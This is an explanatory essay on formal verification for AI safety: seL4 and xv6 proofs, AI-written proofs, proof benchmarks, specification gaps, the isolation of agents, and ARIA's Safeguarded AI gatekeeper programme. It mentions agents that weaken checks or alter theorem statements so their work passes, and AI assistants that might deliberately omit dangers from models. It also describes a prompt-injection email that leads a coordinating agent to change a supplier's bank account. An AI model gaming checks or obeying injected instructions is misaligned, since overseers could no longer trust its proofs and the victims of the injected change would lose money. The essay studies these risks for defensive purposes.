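Fisher and colleagues count about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof in the seL4 kernel. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct and nine improving their proof tools. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof and supporting material, a smaller count that probably predates later work extending the proofs. At the $350 a line reported in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), the kernel cost about $3 million.

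The speed penalty was small. Sending a message between programs, the most important measure for a microkernel, took 227 processor cycles, about 10% more than the 206 for an unverified relative. Proofs don't run, so they don't slow a program directly. Fisher and colleagues explain that programmers usually speed up critical code by adding shortcuts for common cases. Each shortcut needs more proof, so verification teams stop adding them sooner.

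Changes to seL4 also took a lot of work. Adding one feature required about a person-year of re-verification. Verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a component with ten times the specification takes about a hundred times the effort to verify, while ten separate components of the original size take only ten times the effort. Isolation can therefore reduce the work of verifying the rest of a system, because engineers can prove each module correct separately.

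### Proofs written by AI

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel written for teaching, down to its machine code.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | About 10,000 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | About 480,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Effort to prove it | 11 person-years | 102 days for two researchers and their agents |
| Several cores and direct memory access | Not covered | Covered |
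| Programs can't learn each other's data | Proved | Not proved |

The AI subscriptions cost under $3,000, not counting rented computers or the researchers' time. The researchers designed the proof framework and wrote 160,000 words of prompts. After a typical change to xv6, the agents needed 35 minutes to repair the proofs. Most repairs were mechanical. The longest took 12.2 hours, after a change that altered the specification. That is far less than the person-year for seL4's new feature, although the two changes may not have been equally difficult.

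The agents' work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines, because a proof checker checks them. But people have to trust the definitions that give the final theorem its meaning. These include about 4,600 lines plus a standard model of the processor with another 21,000, which together are almost four times as long as the kernel. Testing the researchers' model of the machine against an emulator and two hardware designs revealed 35 differences. For example, the model's disk handled requests in order, while the emulated one sometimes reordered them. The researchers corrected the model and then had to revise the proof.

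Other projects have produced even more proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the main property is that the libraries do not fail on any input up to 64 megabytes. The project could work at this scale because it derived the specifications automatically from existing tests that feed programs unusual inputs, but a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents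 wrote over three million lines of proof for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

Verified code also doesn't have to be slow. In *GenDB-V* (2026), agents write database code together with its proofs, and the compiler removes the proofs before the program runs.

### The latest benchmark scores

Researchers measure this ability mainly in three languages. Dafny and Verus, an extension of Rust, send most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver fails. In Lean, the programmer builds the proof from explicit steps, often with automated tools.

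| Benchmark | What the system must do | Earlier models | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench (Dafny) | Restore missing hints | – | About 89% for the best model |
| VERINA (Lean) | Prove a given program correct | 68.8% for a prover trained for such tasks, at most 24.3% for others | 188 of 189 tasks |
| AlgoVeri (Lean) | Write a program and its proof | At most 23.4% | 77 of 77 tasks |
| NTP4VC (Lean) | Prove conditions taken from real verification projects | At most 3.0% | 588 of 600 conditions |

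The Dafny figure comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which also reports that about 96% of the tasks could be solved by at least one model. The Lean results come from *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Their system running a freely downloadable DeepSeek model achieved the VERINA and AlgoVeri scores and proved 585 of the NTP4VC conditions. Another of their systems, using Claude Fable 5, proved 588. With the DeepSeek model, a task on these three benchmarks cost between 6 and 10 cents on average, including failed attempts.

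Results are lower when the agent must also write the VERINA programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the nine models tested for *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) solved 25.4% of these tasks between them. By August 2026, *P³* (2026) had reached 74.6% with a fixed budget and instructions on which algorithm to use or how fast it should be. The available evidence for Verus is about finished code. One system verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, and the agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) wrote about 87,000 lines of Rust for three verified checkers.

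*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that most benchmarks of this kind supply the specification, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can write one. The supplied specifications also contain mistakes. Ganguly and colleagues' system refuted nine of the NTP4VC conditions and the one VERINA task it couldn't prove, whose specification lacked a necessary condition. A capable prover can expose a specification that requires too much, because no proof exists, but a specification that requires too little is easier to satisfy, so the proof succeeds without revealing the mistake.

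### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose an engineer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers and specifies that the result must be in order:

for all positions i < j in the result: result[i] ≤ result[j]

If the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in order, an AI agent could satisfy it with a one-line program that always returns an empty list. Nothing in an empty list can be out of order, so the proof would be correct even though the routine is useless.

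Requiring the result to have the same length as the input doesn't solve the problem. Given [3, 1, 2], the routine could return [0, 0, 0]. If every number in the result must also come from the input, it could return [1, 1, 1]. The condition that repairs the specification is:

for every value x: the result contains x exactly as many times as the input does

The counting and ordering conditions together allow only one answer. For [3, 1, 2, 1], the result must contain two 1s, one 2 and one 3 in order, so it must be [1, 1, 2, 3]. Sha's unverified sorter met the counting condition automatically, because it could only rearrange the items.

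The repaired specification still doesn't limit how long the routine takes. A program that tried every arrangement until it found the sorted one would satisfy it, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. If the engineer sorts customer orders by date, the specification also doesn't determine which of two orders from the same day comes first. Whether that matters depends on what the engineer wants the list for.

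Similar gaps have appeared in real verified software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security programs, written and verified by AI agents, that still contained defects because no one had specified the properties that would have excluded them. One encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and another program derived a cryptographic key with parts in the wrong order.

Agents can also make a check too easy to pass, deliberately or not. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the agents' own tests passed even though their logical definitions allowed a false proof, which an independent check later caught. One test had compared no files because the file names were wrong, so it passed for the same reason as the empty list. Ganguly and colleagues guard against one form of cheating by having a separate program confirm that the agent has not changed the statement it was supposed to prove,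 though this doesn't improve a bad specification.

### Finding out what the user meant

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the title phrase to mean translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. His example is a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. A program for either version can be proved to meet its specification. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately settle whether a specification is right, so checking specifications is the main bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, reach a similar conclusion, though their company sells verification services.

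Examples of correct results can still reveal a weak specification before anyone writes the program. Lahiri describes a test with two parts. The specification should accept the correct output for each example, and it should reject altered versions of that output. For the sorting routine, take the input [3, 1, 2] and its correct output [1, 2, 3]:

| Output | Ordering condition alone | With the counting condition |
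|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 1, 3] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 2] | Rejects | Rejects |

In Lahiri's research, testing specifications against wrong outputs exposed a flaw that human experts had missed. GPT-4 had written a specification for finding the elements shared by two lists, and the experts had rated it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, without repeats, but an empty result also satisfied it. The repaired specification requires that an element appear in the result if and only if it appears in both inputs. The original catches only one of four wrong outputs, while the repaired version catches all four.

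The method depends on good examples and on realistic mistakes to compare them with. Another approach is to ask the user about cases where plausible programs disagree. In a small study of 15 professional developers, a tool that did this raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Both techniques suit self-contained functions with outputs that a person can recognise as right or wrong. They are much harder to apply to a rule about honest advice or to the acceptable effects of a whole AI system, which the Safeguarded AI programme would need to specify. As happened with the airline's rules, an expert can also approve a formula that allows more than the prose does.

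A complete specification is practical for some narrow tasks. Lahiri describes a system in which AI agents translate the written standards for network messages into a formal language, and a verified compiler turns the formal description into code for reading the messages. The system has produced verified code for 20 standard formats. People still have to check that the formal description matches the standard, but nobody has to write the program separately.

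### An AI agent in its own partition

Alhindi applied seL4's isolation to language-model agents by running each agent and each tool in its own partition. The kernel lets an agent call only the functions it has permission to use. The AgentDojo benchmark puts malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. On two parts of it, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function and 7% of the time when it could call only those its task needed. Without an attack, the restricted agent finished 58% of its tasks and the unrestricted one finished 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

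These figures are a best case, because Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's own solutions. A company would usually have to choose them before knowing the exact task and would probably grant more. The prototype also ran on an emulated processor, in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover, so the experiment supports the design but doesn't yet provide the full guarantee.

Every attack that still succeeded used only functions the agent needed for its own task. An agent that pays bills needs permission to send money, and that permission doesn't restrict who receives it. A separate monitor could compare the payee with the invoice, as in the systems that enforce rules on tool calls. seL4 could prevent the agent from bypassing or altering that monitor, but someone would still have to write the correct rule.

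Permitted messages can also cause harm. In Alhindi's simulated accounts department, one agent read emails and passed information to others. A malicious email led the coordinating agent to change a supplier's bank account in 7 of 40 runs, and the permissions allowed every step. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a small written program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and no account changed in another 40 runs. This worked because the department needed only those four items, but it wouldn't work for an agent that has to summarise a customer's complaint.

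Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem for xv6 has the same limit. It guarantees that untrusted programs in a restricted environment can't corrupt the kernel, but the programs can print anything on the screen. A chatbot allowed only to print text could still give a user dangerous advice.

In the four-term bound on harm, isolation mainly reduces the probability that an action bypasses the compiled part. It limits what a learned component can access, but doesn't determine whether its permitted outputs are good. The HACMS aircraft could keep flying after the testers destroyed the camera software because flight didn't depend on it. A driverless car depends on its vision network, and although a partition can stop that network from overwriting the braking software, the brakes will still respond to whatever distances the network reports.

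## A proposal to guarantee whole AI systems

The proofs about seL4 and xv6 concern what happens inside a computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to certify what an AI system does to the world outside. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have all warned that advanced AI could endanger humanity. A guarantee of the kind they want needs:

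- an environment model, which they call a world model, to predict what would happen if the AI produced a given output
- a safety specification of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the model, in a form that other people can check

The properties that Reluplex checked in the ACAS Xu networks relate one sensor reading to one response. The proposal's specifications instead concern outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt. Even if nobody understands the AI's network, the guarantee can be a proof that violations never happen, an upper bound on their probability, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

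Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | Environment model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
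| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for a few tractable properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | An automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people audit | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
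| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

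They consider a verifier strong from level 8 upwards. On these scales, the ACAS X theorem has a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier. A high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level for another. For example, a level 9 proof that relies on a level 1 environment model is rigorous, but it only applies to a simulator that nobody understands.

### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple also designed a research programme around the idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, high-risk research. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a *gatekeeper*, a specialised AI that works out the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits.

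General-purpose AI would do most of the work of building a guaranteed system. Some AI models would help experts write the specification and a model of the environment, and people would audit both. Others would search for proofs, and a separate process would train a controller that is easy to verify. A small, formally verified program would check the finished proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them. As in the Simplex architecture, a backup policy would take over if verification failed during operation.

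Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade countries to use superhuman AI only inside such systems. In the thesis's simplified game-theoretic model, agreeing to this is rational if the research would take less than 15 years and would meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. Countries might therefore have to forgo up to 95% of that value for over a decade.

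### A certificate for a power grid

Balancing an electricity grid is one of the programme's intended uses, and it meets most of Dalrymple's criteria for an early demonstration. Engineers understand how grids work, existing controllers provide a baseline for comparison, and operators won't adopt AI they can't trust.

| Part | What it would contain for a real grid |
|---|---|
| Environment model | Power stations, lines, batteries, demand and weather, with the ways each can vary or fail |
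| Specification | Limits on frequency and line loads, and on the probability that the AI causes harm that would not have happened if it had done nothing |
| Certificate | Evidence that if the grid starts in a normal state, the probability of breaking a limit within a set time stays below a stated figure |

A much simpler, invented grid shows what a certificate looks like. The grid should run at 50 hertz. Its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Once a minute, a neural network adjusts the batteries to correct any deviation. Let x be the deviation in hertz, g(x) what remains of it after the correction, and w the effect of unpredictable changes in demand and wind. The environment model is:

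next x = g(x) + w

Suppose w averages zero whatever happened before, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01 hertz. The specification requires that the grid, starting at exactly 50 hertz, have at most a 3% chance of deviating by 0.5 hertz or more within an hour.

The verifier first proves that the network at least halves every deviation below 0.5 hertz, using an exhaustive search like the one Reluplex performs. The certificate is the function V(x) = 4x², which is zero at 50 hertz and reaches 1 at the limit. The average value of V a minute later is at most:

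4·g(x)² + 4 × 0.01² ≤ V(x)/4 + 0.0004 ≤ V(x) + 0.0004

So V rises by at most 0.0004 a minute on average, or 0.024 in an hour. Suppose we run many such hours and, whenever the grid reaches the limit, hold V fixed for the rest of that hour. V then ends at 1 or more in those hours and is never negative in the others. An average of at most 0.024 therefore means that the grid reaches the limit in at most 2.4% of all the hours, so the controller meets the specification.

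Finding a suitable function can be hard, but checking this one takes a few lines of arithmetic. The choice of function also affects the bound. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, a certificate based on x⁴ lowers the bound for the same controller from 2.4% to about 0.0035%. An engineer with only the first certificate might reject a controller that is safe enough to use.

### Harms that nobody can define precisely

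The grid has an agreed numerical limit, but many harms do not. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute may match harm well in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a powerful system optimises against it.

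Andrew Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a definition of misinformation based on whether each item is true would not cover it.

One reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. Engineers can define a collision, even though nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. This solves the problem of writing the specification, but the environment model must then describe how often and how the vision network fails. Such failures can be systematic and hard to detect, as with the networks that swapped "pedestrian" and "red light".

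Another reply is to use a conservative specification, which rules out all harmful behaviour along with some harmless behaviour. That suits a power grid, where a tighter frequency limit costs some money. For a chatbot, a rule strict enough to exclude all harmful advice would probably exclude most useful advice too.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of the goal, so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. That's a fair answer to someone who prefers another approach, but it doesn't help anyone write the specification. Only the first two replies help with that, mainly in fields where people already agree on what counts as failure.

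### Whether the model matches the world

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already explained why AI is harder to verify than ordinary software. The correctness of ordinary software depends on a known model of a machine, but robots and many other AI systems act in environments their designers only partly understand.

Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal faults, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk of failure to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that an environment model doesn't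 solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model is accurate enough.

The proponents reply that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a controller that is safe in the model stays safe for n steps in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the grid model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any given minute. The guarantee then has a 99.994% chance of holding for an hour, but only a 59% chance of holding for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a short period and verifying it again before continuing. Each certificate is then more likely to hold, but the risk over a year is the same unless the new verification detects that the model has become inaccurate.

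Engineers would also need evidence for the value of ε. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million minutes of records, or nearly six years, in which the model never failed. They would also have to assume that the future will resemble those years. The probabilistic reply keeps the guarantee from claiming too much, but the guarantee then depends partly on the kind of testing that the proposal was meant to improve on.

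A conservative model avoids some of these probabilities by listing what could happen without estimating how likely it is. Suppose the disturbance in the toy grid could be up to 0.2 hertz each minute. A deviation that starts at 0.4 or less then stays there, because half of 0.4 plus 0.2 is 0.4, so the grid never reaches the limit. If the disturbance could be 0.3 hertz, the proof fails, because three shocks in the same direction could produce deviations of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, the last of which exceeds the limit. The operator would need a stronger controller, probably with more batteries. This approach works when engineers can list everything that might happen and afford to prepare for it. For a power grid, the list would have to include a sudden failure at a large power station.

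The system can also monitor whether events fit the model and switch to the backup if they don't, although, as with ACAS X, the warning may come too late.

A bolder reply is that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This reply is the weakest. An AI's knowledge might be spread across billions of weights in a form nobody can turn into an auditable model. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof must cover every plan the specification would allow.

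Using AI to help write the model creates another risk, because the AI may leave out a danger, by mistake or deliberately. The proof checker can reject a bad proof but can't detect this kind of omission, so people have to find it. Ammann accepts in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, that the benefit of AI assistance still depends on how aligned and reliable the assistants are.

### DNA and the narrower question

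Critics often use the example of DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. Dickson points out that biology is far from having the model of the human body this would require. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's initial state, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

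A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dickson attacks an extreme version of the idea. Elsewhere in the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this does not require simulating a body. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a program can compare each order with the list, and engineers can prove that the comparison works.

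The commenter is right that this narrower guarantee is feasible, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list. The paper also proposes assessing any sequence, and restricting the domain gives up that broader guarantee, which would have protected people against new pathogens.

### Proofs about very large networks

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that networks are far too large to verify, since even a small language model has a few billion parameters. A model with 3 billion is roughly 230,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the mathematics, but the conclusions might then not apply to the real network.

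The proponents have a good answer, which is to verify something smaller. A gatekeeper can check each output instead of the network that produced it. For example, a large model could propose the next day's schedule for every power station, and the gatekeeper could test the schedule against the environment model. Dalrymple's thesis also proposes training and certifying a small controller for the task.

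In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a third option, which is to extract an algorithm from a trained network and prove it correct. In what Tegmark calls a toy example, researchers used an automated method to extract an addition algorithm, rewrite it in Python and prove it correct for all numbers. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit programs can compete with learning at the tasks learning does best, and the attempts to replace attention heads with programs support that doubt.

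Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with modelling and specification, at least until it was too late to matter. AI has since written proofs for xv6 and widely used libraries, so the prediction about proofs has come true faster than most people expected. Dickson still looks largely right about modelling and specification. Even for xv6, the researchers had to correct their model of the machine, and a computer is much easier to describe than a city's electricity supply.

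A large proof must also apply to the machine that people use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a synthesiser matches the one in its proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that reveals tampering, but they also expect certificates to support agreements between parties who don't trust one another, which makes the requirement very demanding. Ammann lists this problem as unsolved.

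### Advice to people

A gatekeeper for a chatbot would have to predict what people do with the chatbot's answers. Dickson notes that someone might post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developers wouldn't know whose minds to model.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for every behaviour in the set. This works for a car, which can allow for a pedestrian walking in any direction at up to a certain speed, but not for conversation. Some of the things a reader might do with a paragraph about household chemicals will cause harm, so the gatekeeper must block the paragraph if the set includes them. If they are left out, the proof doesn't cover them.

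The remaining reply is to restrict guarantees to narrow tasks. That is sensible for grids and delivery routes, but it means accepting the objection for general-purpose assistants, which are how most people use AI. It also doesn't stop anyone from using an unrestricted system instead. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a question-answering tool becomes an agent as soon as someone asks it for the best next action and connects the answer to a robot. Tegmark's remedy is a law prohibiting general AI that lacks quantitative safety bounds. If the critics are right about advice, such a law would effectively ban general-purpose chatbots above some level of capability.

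### What happened to the UK programme

ARIA backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The original plan had separate areas for tools, machine learning and applications, and included £18 million for one organisation to develop the AI parts of the gatekeeper. Nine teams were working on the applications area by April 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

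ARIA cancelled the £18 million award before choosing a winner. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon have most of the skills the award was meant to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no winner. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

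In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to the tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI-related threats, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, those projects were meant to show a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA thinks the pace of progress has proved this assumption false.

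ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives a technical reason for the new focus. An attack that only sends data to a computer has to exploit the behaviour of code, and engineers can in principle describe that behaviour completely. If they prove that a program stays within its specification, an attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. The call cites the HACMS helicopter as evidence that this can work. It excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit misconfigured systems or tamper with suppliers, and estimates that the remaining "pure cyber" attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cybercrime.

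ARIA doesn't treat the proofs as sufficient even there. The call divides projects into eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose the next target. By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

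The early application projects could not have tested the gatekeeper. Dalrymple's thesis set out the first phase as part-time work to learn what users needed and to draft models and specifications by hand, before the other teams' tools were ready. ARIA let those projects run to their scheduled end. Its programme page features one of them, SAILS, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems. This is useful groundwork, but it has not yet produced a certified controller that outperforms an existing one, which was the programme's original test of success.

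ARIA's reasons for changing its plan concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement between countries, and Ammann still lists energy systems among later applications. The change is therefore not evidence that a gatekeeper can't work for a power grid. But it does undermine Dalrymple's route from a technical demonstration to worldwide safety, which depended on countries or companies choosing to wait.

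The choice of cybersecurity also gives the critics some support. ARIA argues for it on the grounds that code has a bounded set of behaviours that engineers can describe. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds argue that biology and human affairs lack this property. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications, Ammann concedes that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems "remains genuinely hard". The cybersecurity projects, due to finish by the end of November 2027, should show how well AI-assisted teams can do this for software, but they won't test a model of a power grid or of the people who rely on it.
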